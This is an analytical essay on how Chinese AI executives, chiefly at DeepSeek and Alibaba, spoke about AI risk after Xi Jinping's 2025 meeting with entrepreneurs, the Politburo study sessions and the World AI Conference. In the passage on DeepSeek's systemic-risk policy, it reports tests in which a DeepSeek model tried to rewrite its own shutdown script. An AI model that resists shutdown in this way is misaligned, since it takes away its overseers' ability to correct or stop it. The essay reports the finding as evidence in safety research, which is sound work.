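On 17 February 2025 Xi Jinping met the heads of leading private companies in Beijing. Liang Wenfeng, whose start-up DeepSeek had stunned the industry a month earlier with a cheap and powerful model, sat in the front row. The meeting set no rules for AI, but it showed founders how the leadership regarded them, and founders who feel secure may speak more freely, including about AI's risks. DeepSeek is a good test of this because it enjoyed so much official favour and its people said so little in public that most of it can be reviewed.

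### What Xi told private business

Six executives spoke before Xi, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025). They were Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, Wang Chuanfu of the carmaker BYD, Liu Yonghao of the agricultural group New Hope, Yu Renrong of Will Semiconductor, Wang Xingxing of Unitree Robotics and Lei Jun of Xiaomi. Liang was in the audience, as were Pony Ma of Tencent and Jack Ma of Alibaba. Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders* lists both Mas among the people in the front row.

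Xi told the entrepreneurs that this was a prime time for private companies. He promised fair competition, easier financing and an end to arbitrary fines and inspections. In return, he expected them to be patriotic, obey the law and, in Geopolitechs' translation, "align their thinking and actions with the Party's assessment" of the situation at home and abroad. He said their difficulties were temporary and they should have confidence. These remarks do not appear to encourage entrepreneurs to warn the public about a new technology.

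The longer Chinese readout of Xi's remarks doesn't mention AI or *anquan*. The word "risk" appears once, in a sentence of management advice where Xi asks companies to improve their "risk prevention mechanisms" and also discusses shareholders, internal supervision and finding successors.

Observers took the meeting to mean that pressure on technology firms was easing, because Jack Ma attended. He had dropped out of public view in November 2020, at the start of the crackdown on the sector. RIETI, a Japanese research institute, described his presence as a sign that the government was moving from strict regulation to support. The law firm Loeb & Loeb noted in *Xi's Messages From Private Enterprise Symposium—Is the Tech Crackdown Over?* (2025) that Xi had last held a similar forum in November 2018. But Xi also reminded the audience that companies of every kind would answer for illegal conduct.

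### Liang before the success

Liang made his fortune with a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and founded DeepSeek in 2023. In July 2024 he said, "Our goal is still to go for AGI," and explained that the best people want to solve the world's hardest problems (Reuters, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, 2025). He treated AGI as a goal and a way to recruit, and neither remark mentions a danger.

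Liang's other public statements seem to have been similar. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, concluded in the summer of 2025 that DeepSeek and its leaders "do not discuss extreme risks from AI". Liang may well have thought about these risks, but he had no record of warnings to build on or retreat from when the leadership began to favor him.

According to a February 2025 report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Liang last spoke to the media in July 2024, the month of the Third Plenum. The Party's new interest in AI safety does not seem to have encouraged him to talk, though his silence may have had no political reason, since his former employer called him "low-key and introverted." DeepSeek did sign the AI Safety Commitments in December 2024.

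### Fame and silence

On 20 January 2025, Premier Li Qiang held a symposium in Beijing and asked Liang for his "opinions and suggestions", according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing* (2025). By the end of the month, DeepSeek's R1 model had triggered a global stock sell-off of more than $1 trillion. The meeting with Xi followed in February.

DeepSeek did not use its new standing to speak publicly. Less than a week after the meeting, it took part in a developers' conference in Shanghai, but only in closed-door sessions with undisclosed guest lists (Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Pioneer DeepSeek Opts for Closed-Door Sessions at 2025 GDC* (2025)). A few days later, Reuters reported, in a story carried by Dawn, that Beijing had told the company "not to engage with the media without approval", citing one unnamed person familiar with official thinking.

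If the report is right, the order covered all contact with journalists. Nothing in it suggests that officials were worried about what DeepSeek might say on AI risk in particular. They had other reasons to be nervous, since a comment about where the company got its chips could have caused trouble with the US government.

There were reports of further controls, also from unnamed sources:

- The authorities told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, the Wall Street Journal found (The Korea Times' *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (2025)).
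- High-Flyer was holding the passports of key DeepSeek staff, according to a report by The Information that NDTV's *DeepSeek asks staff not to leave China, takes away passports* summarises.

These controls could have reduced talk of catastrophe without anyone intending it. Chinese company leaders had signed their strongest warnings alongside foreign scientists, and engineers without passports cannot travel to Venice or London to sign similar ones.

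Liang also had a commercial motive for keeping his distance from official events. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that he was wary of investors with government links because he thought ties to Beijing would make foreigners less willing to use his models (The Standard's *DeepSeek founder in no rush to make money*).

"Silence" here means that nobody from DeepSeek was giving speeches or interviews in these months. The company kept releasing models and technical work. Its written statements on risk were routine compliance language. On a page explaining how its models work, DeepSeek calls itself a team "dedicated to exploring AGI" and says that the explanation will protect users' "right to know and control" and reduce the risks of improper use.

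### Two appearances in autumn 2025

In September 2025 DeepSeek's head of AI governance, Wu Shaoqing, joined a panel on ethical guard rails for AI at an open-source event in Hangzhou, the company's home city. tech360.tv mentions the panel, and the Future of Life Institute dates it to September. "Ethical guard rails" can mean anything from content filters to keeping models from helping terrorists, so the topic alone doesn't establish how Wu described the risks. Wu knew the more alarming arguments, having acknowledged possible "extreme risks" as a co-author of the Science article.

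DeepSeek may also have been testing for risks more than it disclosed. That month the South China Morning Post reported, from unnamed sources, that the company had evaluated its models for frontier risks and published nothing about it. Experts suggested in the Taiwanese outlet DIGITIMES that Chinese companies keep quiet about such findings because Beijing is watchful about threats from AI and they want to avoid damaging market confidence. American companies publish theirs partly because it helps them raise money. If that is true, a company's public statements are a poor measure of its private concern, perhaps especially at the companies the state watches most closely.

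The second appearance, on 7 November 2025, drew far more attention. Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, spoke at the World Internet Conference, which the government organises in Wuzhen, alongside the heads of five other technology companies from Hangzhou. Reuters, in a report republished by TechCentral, called this DeepSeek's first public appearance in almost a year, although Wu had appeared on stage in September and Reuters itself mentioned Liang's meeting with Xi in the same report.

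Someone asked Chen about DeepSeek's global success and how its open-source approach would help AI progress. It was a friendly question, and he could easily have given a friendly answer. Instead he talked about three periods, which Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025) sets out in detail:

| Period | What Chen expected | The role of technology companies |
|---|---|---|
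| Next 3–5 years | A "honeymoon", with people using AI to solve harder and harder problems | "Evangelists" who spread the technology |
| 5–10 years | AI replaces some jobs | "Whistle-blowers" who tell the public which jobs and skills are at risk |
| 10–20 years | AI may replace most human labour and destabilise society | "Guardians" who keep people safe and help rebuild the social order |

Reuters translated the last role as "defender". Chen said he was "extremely positive about the technology" but negative about its likely effect on society.

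The harm Chen described was mass unemployment and the upheaval that follows, which makes this general risk language. He came close to discussing loss of control once, when he argued that earlier inventions were tools of human intelligence, while AI could become an independent intelligence and perhaps surpass ours. People who fear losing control of AI often start from the same premise, but Chen concluded from it that the new machines might not create enough jobs to replace the old ones. The Future of Life Institute cited his talk as a sign that DeepSeek's staff were engaging with existential risk, but that overstates what he said.

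Gizmodo's *'I View the Impact It Could Have on Society Negatively.'* was more cynical, saying that Chen sounded like "the literal party line" and noting that Xi had called for a global body to govern AI about a week earlier. Geopolitechs' *Full Transcript* shows that Chen did use official vocabulary in his opening remarks, where he linked DeepSeek's openness to a "shared future in cyberspace", a long-standing Party slogan. But the slogan was about sharing technology. On jobs, the Party's own study guide for the Third Plenum had said only that AI could change employment. Chen was unusually gloomy by comparison, telling the same state conference that AI might take over nearly all human work and that companies like his would have to protect people from the consequences.

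The other five companies sent their founders, but Liang sent a researcher, Chen, whose remarks the company could treat as one employee's opinion if officials disliked them. If DeepSeek did need approval for media contact, someone very likely cleared Chen's appearance in front of the world's press. The talk is decent evidence that officials would tolerate a bleak forecast about jobs, but much weaker evidence of what DeepSeek's staff would have said without asking permission.

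### A leak, a WeChat post and a policy

In mid-2026 DeepSeek closed its first funding round with outside investors, raising about $7 billion, 40% of it from Liang. In July a purported transcript of a four-hour talk Liang had given to investors spread across the Chinese internet. He put AGI ahead of profit and expected to keep his best models open, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* lists other topics, including pricing, Huawei's chips and the gap in computing power with the United States, but not safety. Investors are an odd audience for a warning about AI, and Bloomberg could not verify the transcript. If it is genuine, though, it is the closest available record of Liang speaking privately.

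Within days of the leak, DeepSeek told prospective investors that it was suspending its next funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by the reports, according to people close to the talks cited by Fan and Li (2026) in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. The remarks that went viral were about China's dependence on Nvidia chips and its lag behind American AI. Fan and Li mention no official reprimand, so the reported consequence was one Liang imposed on his own company. Still, given how he reacted to a leak about chips, Liang is unlikely to start speculating in public about human extinction.

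One of his developers was less careful, writing on WeChat on 14 September 2026 that humanity had never hesitated to destroy itself. He argued that if he quit, or deliberately slowed a model's training, other companies would carry on and crush him, so he had no choice but to join a brutal arms race. The South Korean site iNews24 reported that the post drew more than 100,000 views in two days, mostly because he had compared Anthropic controlling AGI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The next day he wrote that these were only his personal views.

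The line about self-destruction is catastrophic-risk language, but most of the post was about the inequality that would result if a few companies kept the best AI for themselves and left everyone else with weak versions. TC260 published version 3.0 of its Framework on the same day, but his complaint was about Anthropic and OpenAI.

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek itself published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risk". According to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), the company says that frontier models may already have the potential to cause systemic harm and names four areas of concern: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Some of this is catastrophic-risk language. Liu (2026) begins *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* by remarking that DeepSeek, too, has started to pay attention to the risk of AI getting out of control.

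The policy mostly governs when DeepSeek may release a model's weights for anyone to download. The company compares each new model with its rivals in each of the four areas, because a model that is mediocre overall could still be the most dangerous one available in biology, say. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes the resulting tiers:

| Tier | Capability in a risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
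|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Pass the normal safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, below the best closed ones | Analyse the red lines, reduce the risks and get approval from an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the best closed models | As for L2, and show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

DeepSeek also has to test each model without the safety filters that run on its own servers, because people who download the weights don't get those filters. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the filters make a large difference. In tests Concordia AI published about a week before the policy, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them.

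DeepSeek's approach has weak points. The tiers are relative, so a dangerous model can count as L1 if someone else has already released a stronger one, although it would still have to pass the safety assessment. The company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of L3 models. Most committee members are DeepSeek staff. Liu doubts that companies will always keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

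An official signal may have prompted the policy, because Xi had mentioned loss of control in July 2026 and version 3.0 of the Framework discussed it at length in September, both shortly before the policy came out. But there are many other possible causes. DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, not from TC260, although the laboratory is state-backed. "Systemic risk" is the term in the European Union's AI Act, and the four areas closely match those in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which matters to a company with users in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced safety measures in the previous three weeks. DeepSeek was also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Fan and Li, and investors like to see that a company is managing its risks. The Concordia AI result probably came too late to be the main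 cause, because a company can hardly design a release policy and set up a committee in a week.

### Did political favour make it easier to speak?

The argument that official favor made DeepSeek freer to discuss AI risk rests mainly on Chen's forecast. The government had made the company a symbol of Chinese success against American sanctions, so officials could not easily accuse it of running down Chinese technology when it was pessimistic. Chen gave his forecast at a state event, and a year later DeepSeek published a policy that named loss of control as a risk. There are no reports that either caused trouble with the authorities.

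The opposing argument is that official favour made every unscripted remark riskier. The reported restrictions on media contact and travel all followed DeepSeek's success. Liang's comments to a private meeting became national news, whereas a careless remark from a little-known start-up can go unnoticed. Zhipu's chief executive signed a statement on AI red lines in March 2024, when his company was far less famous than DeepSeek later became.

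Wang Xingxing of Unitree was one of the six who addressed Xi, so he had at least as much favour as Liang, yet he came to Wuzhen in person nine months later. He talked about the shortage of good data for training robots and said he was optimistic about humanoids, but did not criticise AI. Liang's absence from the stage therefore probably had a more specific cause than official favour, either his own temperament or DeepSeek's exposed position in the rivalry with the United States.

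The meeting with Xi seems to have changed little for Liang. He had stopped giving interviews seven months earlier, and he was not known for warnings before then. The second case fits the rest of the company better. After February 2025, DeepSeek mostly discussed risk in forms that somebody could check beforehand, such as a panel at a state conference or a policy document on its website. The WeChat post was the exception, and its author was backing away from it within a day.

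## The April 2025 Politburo session and the heads of established companies

Xi's published remarks to entrepreneurs in February 2025 did not mention AI. On 25 April he gave the Politburo a speech about AI and said that it brought "unprecedented risks and challenges". If company leaders follow Xi's lead, some of them should have said more about risk in the months that followed. But Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, gave a long speech in September about building machines cleverer than people and said nothing in it about risk.

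### What a study session is

Roughly every six weeks, the Politburo holds a "collective study session" on one policy issue. A translator's note in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) explains that an expert lectures, the members discuss the lecture and Xi gives a speech. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk writes that Party staff choose the expert and help prepare the lecture, sometimes through three dress rehearsals. One professor spent more than three months preparing for a 2013 session. After that much preparation, the lecture is unlikely to surprise Xi. The sessions mostly settle and spread a view he already holds, though action sometimes follows. A 2023 session on the governance of the armed forces came a few months before a purge of generals.

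The public sees only Xinhua's readout, a summary of Xi's remarks. Officials draw on these readouts for policy. In 2021, for example, the industry ministry quoted a 2019 study session in its guidance on blockchain. Other institutions assign them as reading. 北京理工大学's *5月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2025), a study guide from the Beijing Institute of Technology, included the April readout among 12 required texts for staff and students. The guide lists it by its headline, which calls for persisting in self-reliance, emphasising application and promoting the healthy and orderly development of AI. The headline does not mention risk, although Xi talked about it.

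### Who was supposed to do what

Xinhua summarised Xi's speech in six paragraphs. Four are mainly about development, one is about risk and one is about international cooperation.

In the part of his remarks on development, Xi called for breakthroughs in advanced chips and basic software, faster scientific research using AI, and wider use of AI in industry. He promised support through tax policy, government procurement and education. He also admitted that China still had weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies, according to CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*. Four days later he visited a Shanghai start-up centre focused on large models, which must have reinforced his call for more AI.

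In a two-sentence paragraph on risk, Xi said that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and risks. To keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", he called for faster work on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical standards, and for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. He did not name a harm, so the passage fits none of the three categories of risk language.

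The readout mentions companies only in the part on development. Xi wanted an enterprise-led innovation system, and Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* calls this the top leadership's first explicit endorsement of that idea, since China had traditionally relied on universities and research institutes. The tasks in the risk paragraph belong mostly to the state. A chief executive could therefore do everything the readout required of companies without mentioning AI's dangers.

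The readout uses "controllable" in both of its usual senses. In the passage on chips and software it means free of foreign dependence (自主可控), and in the risk paragraph it means that AI itself can be controlled (可控). The first sense is much easier for an executive to promote.

Specialists whom DigiChina asked about the readout disagreed over how much had changed. Scott Singer considered it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far and expected regulation to follow soon. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little was new. The readout does not mention generative AI, large language models, agents, AGI or superintelligence. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that Chinese leaders had never before called AI risks "unprecedented", but that Xi did not specify which risks he meant. Wagner and Zhou's reading seems the most accurate, because the language was stronger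 than before but no more specific.

### Four sessions compared

| Session | Subject | Lecturer | Risk in the readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2018 | AI | Gao Wen, Peking University | Analyse and prevent "potential risks" |
| 28 February 2025 | A safer China | Li Yan, Southwest University of Political Science and Law | AI listed among threats to public safety |
| 25 April 2025 | AI | Zheng Nanning, Xi'an Jiaotong University | "Unprecedented risks"; monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
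| 30 January 2026 | Future industries | Yu Xiaohui, CAICT | Guard against "related risks" |

The Politburo had held only one earlier session on AI, in 2018. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) shows that the remarks on risk came at the end of a long paragraph about using AI in schools, hospitals, local government and public security. Xi asked for research on legal, ethical and social issues, and wanted AI to be "secure, reliable, and controllable". The Chinese phrase is the same as in 2025, though the translations differ. By April 2025, risk had its own paragraph, and Xi was asking for working systems as well as rules.

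AI was a small part of the February 2025 session on public safety, which treated it as one more hazard for officials to manage. China Daily's *Xi stresses advancing Peaceful China Initiative to higher level* (2025) reports that Xi also spoke about crime, public complaints and the Party's control of the police and courts. He told Party committees to treat development and security as equally "hard truths", according to Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026). The April session treated AI mainly as an industry to build up, so companies had more reason to read that text but less to see a warning in it.

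There are two theories about where the April wording on monitoring and emergencies came from. ChinaTalk compares it to the document CnAISDA shared in Paris that February, which proposed early warning thresholds for catastrophic risks, and concludes that top leaders were listening to safety-minded scholars such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan. Wagner and Zhou point to similar mechanisms in ethics guidelines from 2021 and in the National Emergency Response Plan, which the government had revised two months before the session. The emergency plan is the simpler explanation, since governments also use monitoring, warning and response to deal with floods and epidemics. But Xue had lectured the Politburo on emergency management in 2019, so some of the same people could have influenced the wording under either theory.

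There is a similar dispute over Xi's statement that AI could be an "international public good". Singer traced the idea to the statement that Chinese and foreign scientists signed in Venice in 2024. ChinaTalk's contributor thought some influence was plausible but pointed out that the scientists had called AI *safety* a public good, meaning that every country gains when one reduces the danger. Xi was talking about the benefits of AI, in a passage about helping poorer countries use it.

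### What the January 2026 readout left out

Xi returned to technology risk on 30 January 2026, at a Politburo study session on future industries. The readout, in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, addresses risk only in a general line about guarding against it while keeping regulation flexible.

Four months later the Party journal Qiushi printed the speech itself. In it, Xi repeats the April formula on monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word, then names three new kinds of risk to prepare for: loss of control over technology (技术失控), breakdowns in ethics and misuse of data. *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026) lists the industries he had in mind as quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied intelligence and 6G. The list includes robots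 and other embodied AI, but the warning covers all six fields, so it is compatible with DigiChina's view that Xi first named loss of control as a risk of AI specifically in July 2026.

This delay makes it hard to match executives' remarks to official signals by date. Xi used the phrase in January, but a company that relied on Xinhua could not have known until the speech came out in June. A bland readout can also leave out the specifics of a speech. Xi may have named particular dangers in April 2025 too, but executives could respond only to what Xinhua published, unless somebody in the room told them more.

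### Why Zheng Nanning?

Zheng Nanning is an engineer working on computer vision, pattern recognition and robotics. He co-founded an AI institute at Xi'an Jiaotong University in 1986, later ran the university for over a decade, and started a well-known competition for driverless cars. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* notes that he has rarely discussed large models in public. Toner thought the choice of Zheng suggested that the Politburo was not especially interested in the newest developments. His background does suit a session about applying AI in factories and vehicles, though.

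ChinaTalk's contributor drew a more hopeful conclusion from Zheng's record. Zheng has called AI a double-edged sword, warned that technology has caused disasters for humanity, and wanted philosophers and lawyers to help deal with the risks. Gao Wen, the 2018 lecturer, co-wrote a 2021 paper on the security risks of AGI. The contributor therefore compared Xi's chosen experts to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known scientists who warn about AI.

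That seems too generous to Zheng. Bengio and Hinton have made the danger of advanced AI a central part of their public work, whereas the remarks by Zheng that ChinaTalk reports are balanced comments of the kind many senior engineers make. He has also named giving machines self-awareness and emotions as one of the field's three great challenges, by which he meant a goal to achieve. His selection shows that someone who talks about risk in general terms was acceptable, but not that Xi wanted to hear about machines escaping human control.

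### The warnings Alibaba had already heard

Officials and academics were discussing the risks of AI before the session. On 15 April 2025 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in Qiushi that AI was developing explosively and could reshape civilisation and the global balance of power. He wanted stronger risk assessment. Two weeks earlier, researchers at a think tank under the science ministry had warned that people could use AI to design biological weapons or plan attacks with them.

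Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, took one of these warnings directly to a company. In February he had argued in a Party-run journal that existential risk from AI belonged on the national security agenda. On 3 April, three weeks before the Politburo met, he said in a presentation to Alibaba that "the more critical risk posed by AI is existential risk", according to Concordia AI.

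Alibaba's own account of its safety work was much narrower. On 17 April it published a chapter on safety and governance, part of a longer report with a standards institute under the industry ministry. The chapter describes real engineering:

- Moyu, a platform on which testers attack and defend models under realistic conditions;
- RedChain, a tool that generates attacks automatically, in several languages and over several rounds of conversation;
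- libraries of pre-approved answers to common questions, with filters for everything else;
- a matrix that rates each use of AI by its possible effect on public safety, privacy, social order and the economy.

It also argues that licences for open AI models may need to restrict use more than ordinary open-source software licences do. Concordia AI found the disclosure unusually detailed for a Chinese developer, but also found that the work mostly served to comply with Chinese rules and left out catastrophic risks. The disclosure came a week before Xi's speech, so it is a fair baseline for Alibaba, which wrote about safety in compliance language, with some general risk language in the matrix.

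### Eddie Wu's road to superintelligence

Wu gave his speech on 24 September 2025 at Alibaba's annual cloud conference in Hangzhou. He called AGI inevitable and said it would be only the beginning, because AI would go on to surpass people and improve itself. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) has a full transcript, in which he describes three stages:

1. AI learns from people, by absorbing the knowledge they have put into text.
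2. AI assists people. Someone sets a goal, and the system breaks it into steps, uses tools and acts in the real world. Wu placed the present here.
3. AI surpasses people. It gathers raw data from the physical world directly, builds its own training infrastructure and upgrades its own design.

In the second stage people define the goals. Wu did not say who would define them in the third. A person worried about loss of control would ask exactly that, because a system that redesigns itself might not keep the goals its makers gave it. Wu went on to say that once AI passed this "singularity", humanity would in effect press the accelerator. (At Davos in January, Ding Xuexiang had put the brakes first.)

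Towards the end, Wu himself asked how people will coexist with an intelligence beyond their own. He answered, "We are optimistic about the future," and talked about programmers who give an instruction in the evening and have a finished system by morning. The words "risk", "safety", "security" and "control" do not appear in the transcript of his speech. The closest he came to expressing a concern was saying that the current way of accessing models through the cloud does not protect privacy well enough.

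Alibaba knew about the risks Wu left out of his speech. The company had helped with version 2.0 of TC260's Framework, which came out just over a week before the speech and insists on human control. Wu also described the way forward as much the same kind of self-improvement that version 3.0 warned of a year later.

### Which part of the readout did he repeat?

Wu did not cite Xi or the Politburo, and he used none of the readout's slogans. The overlap is in subject matter:

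| Subject in the April readout | Wu's speech |
|---|---|
| Chips and basic software of China's own | Alibaba's self-developed chips, storage systems and networks |
| Spreading AI through industry | AI at work in logistics, manufacturing, finance and medicine |
| Computing infrastructure | 380 billion yuan over three years, with more to follow |
| AI for scientific research | Superintelligence that finds new medicines and materials |
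| Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response | No mention |
| Help for developing countries | No mention, apart from open models for developers worldwide |

The match between Wu's remarks and the readout is poor evidence that Wu was following it, because a company that sells cloud computing would talk about chips, data centres and industrial customers whatever the Politburo had studied. The match does fit the idea that executives took up the development message but not the risk message.

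The main theme of his speech, superintelligence, did not come from official documents. Xi had not mentioned AGI or superintelligence in April, and the State Council's AI+ plan did not present AGI as the driver of the changes it called for. In *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, an essay that ChinaTalk republished, Afra says the speech echoes Silicon Valley and calls it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence. During the crackdown that began in 2020, Alibaba's leaders gave up grand visions and talked about compliance and stability. Afra thinks the mood changed with DeepSeek's success.

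If she is right, company leaders did gain more freedom to speak in 2025, and Wu used it to express optimism. This is a problem for the simplest form of the hypothesis, that more freedom to speak leads to more talk of danger. A founder can also feel safe enough to predict superintelligence in public without mentioning the risks.

Money is another explanation. Introducing Afra's essay, ChinaTalk's editor wrote that Wu seemed sincere, but that the rise in Alibaba's share price probably explained more. Investors were rewarding companies for bold plans, and Wu was asking them to support a vast building programme. He expected the energy use of Alibaba Cloud's data centres to grow tenfold between 2022 and 2032, and thought only five or six cloud platforms in the world would reach the necessary size. Warning investors that AI might escape human control would not have helped him make that case.

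Wu could have included a sentence about "safe, reliable and controllable" AI without political risk, because Xi himself had called the technology's risks unprecedented at the April session five months earlier. Wu heads one of China's largest AI developers, but he evidently felt no pressure to repeat Xi's words on AI risk, unlike the companies that rushed to repeat "common prosperity" in 2021.

The occasion doesn't fully explain the omission either. Wu spoke on 7 November at the state-run World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, where, according to zhangxinyue (2025) in the business site TMTPost, he again presented three stages towards superintelligence and stressed the computing power they would need. A news report is weaker evidence of what a speaker left out than a full transcript. DeepSeek's Chen Deli gave his bleak forecast about jobs at the same conference on the same day, so officials evidently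 tolerated pessimism from speakers there.

### Did executives leave risk to officials and academics?

For Wu the answer is mostly yes, but the division of labour also existed within Alibaba. Its engineers built attack tools, some staff helped TC260, and Fu Hongyu co-authored the Science article that mentioned "extreme risks", while Wu, the chief executive, talked about growth. Alibaba's employees knew and wrote more about risk than his speech alone would suggest, and its leadership was less interested in discussing the subject in public than the Science article would suggest.

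This division probably predates the April session. Alibaba's safety chapter and the warnings from Chen Yixin and Lu Chuanying all came out earlier. The readout confirmed an arrangement that suited everyone, in which the state would write the rules and watch for emergencies while companies built the technology.

The optimism of Alibaba's Wu does not show that the heads of Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, Qihoo 360, iFlytek or SenseTime were silent about risk. Some of them had different incentives. Zhou Hongyi's company, Qihoo 360, sells security products, so if he gave a warning after April, its timing alone would not show that he was responding to Xi. A warning from the head of Tencent or Baidu would be more informative, especially if it mentioned a harm that was not in the readout.

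## The World AI Conference and the 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan

Executives speak differently to investors, scientists and officials, so it is hard to compare what one told cloud customers in 2025 with what another told professors in 2024. The World AI Conference (WAIC) makes comparison easier because it has brought roughly the same mix of people together in Shanghai every year since 2018. Its 2023 co-sponsors included the city government, the CAC, the industry ministry and the economic planning agency (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2023), so executives who spoke there did so in front of their regulators.

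WAIC is also a trade fair. In 2023 the organisers planned more than 100 procurement tours and over 20 meetings to match buyers with sellers. Executives there may not mention danger because they are trying to sell products, so their silence in any one year is weak evidence of their views on risk, and a change from one year to the next would be stronger evidence.

The leadership had mentioned problems with AI at WAIC from the start. In a letter to the first conference in 2018, Xi wrote that AI would bring "new issues" in law, security, employment, ethics and governance (Thome, 2026, *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*). Later conferences differed in the rank of the officials who came and the place of safety on the programme.

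| Conference | Most senior official | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 6–8 July 2023 | Chen Jining, Shanghai Party secretary and Politburo member | Smaller forums; the two plenaries covered innovation and industry |
| 4–7 July 2024 | Premier Li Qiang | One of three main forums covered global AI governance |
| 26–28 July 2025 | Premier Li Qiang | One of two plenaries covered development and safety |
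| 17–20 July 2026 | Xi Jinping | A main theme of Xi's opening speech, and prominent in the forums |

### 2023 and 2024: just before the documents came out

The 2023 conference closed on 8 July, and the Interim Measures became public on 13 July. The 2024 conference closed on 7 July, eight days before the Third Plenum began. Executives who spoke at either conference could not have been responding to the text that came out afterwards, although in 2023 they could have read the April draft of the Measures. Dating their remarks only by month could obscure this order.

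Safety was a minor topic at the 2023 conference. "Rule of law and security" was one of ten themes, alongside blockchain and the metaverse, and smaller forums dealt with governance and ethics. CGTN's *Developing trustworthy and responsible AI essential* (2023) reported that more than 30 large language models appeared at the conference as Chinese companies tried to catch up with ChatGPT.

Chinese executives talked about practical uses for these models. Huawei's rotating chairman, Ken Hu, said his company was concentrating on computing power and on bringing AI into "hundreds of industries", according to Shanghai Information Office's *AIGC and robots take spotlight as WAIC 2023 opens in Shanghai* (2023). Tang Daosheng, who heads Tencent's cloud business, described a weakness of the product rather than a risk to society when he said that a general-purpose model could solve 70% to 80% of the problems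 in 100 different settings but might not fully meet a company's needs in any one of them. Wenhui Bao (2023), a Shanghai newspaper, took both men's remarks as signs of a move towards models built for particular industries.

Elon Musk warned in a video address to the 2023 opening ceremony that AI could endanger society, and said that regulation would be key and that there was "some chance of a negative future", according to China Daily's *The World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2023* (2023). He also expected the widening gap in computing power between machines and living things to change civilisation fundamentally, according to Huanqiu's *世界人工智能大会(WAIC 2023)开幕* (2023). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a conversation with the founder of the Chinese chip company Horizon Robotics that open source was the only way to make AI platforms safe.

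The organisers therefore gave one of the conference's most prominent slots to a speaker who talked about AI's dangers, with a Politburo member among the guests, before any of the signals from July 2023 onwards. The subject was evidently not taboo, though a Chinese founder might not have been able to say the same. Musk was a foreign celebrity with a large factory in Shanghai, and officials had good reason to indulge him.

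In 2024 the Premier attended WAIC for the first time. Chen Jining announced a Shanghai Declaration on global AI governance, which included a commitment to maintaining AI safety. The leadership had therefore already given AI safety more prominence at WAIC when the Party published its clause on the subject two weeks later.

The most explicit well-documented talk of catastrophe that year was at a forum on frontier safety on 5 July. Concordia AI (2024), which hosted the forum, published a summary of every speech. Zhang Ya-Qin, the former Baidu president, listed loss of control and existential risk from AGI among his concerns and wanted 10% of AI research and development to go to safety. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, warned of possible loss of control as the technology approached what he called "SuperAI". A Peking University professor worried about systems that copy and improve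 themselves. The speakers had some political cover because a city official had mentioned the Bletchley Declaration when opening the event.

None of the speakers worked for a Chinese AI company, and the one who came closest to being a Chinese executive had already left his company. The head of global policy at Hugging Face and the director of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, represented American industry. Scientists at the forum spoke freely about loss of control ten days before the plenum. Chinese executives may have discussed risk at other forums, since Concordia AI chose whom to invite to this one and, by its own count, WAIC had 14 others on safety and governance that year.

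### 2025: a plenary on safety and a keynote on productivity

The 2025 conference was the first held after both the plenum and the Politburo's April session on AI. If those signals had made executives more willing to speak about risk, the conference was an obvious place to do so.

Li Qiang said in his opening speech that AI's "risks and challenges" were "drawing widespread attention" and that humanity should always control the technology. Concordia AI, whose staff attended, found his main messages very similar to those of 2024, although officials published only a summary. DW reported that Li, without naming the United States, also criticised monopolies and warned about the supply of chips and restrictions on the movement of talent.

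Later that day CnAISDA held a three-hour plenary on development and safety, the first WAIC session at that level to focus explicitly on safety. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CAICT released the revised AI Safety Commitments at the same session. It also tests companies' models and collects their reports on the commitments, so developers had practical reasons to pay attention to his warning.

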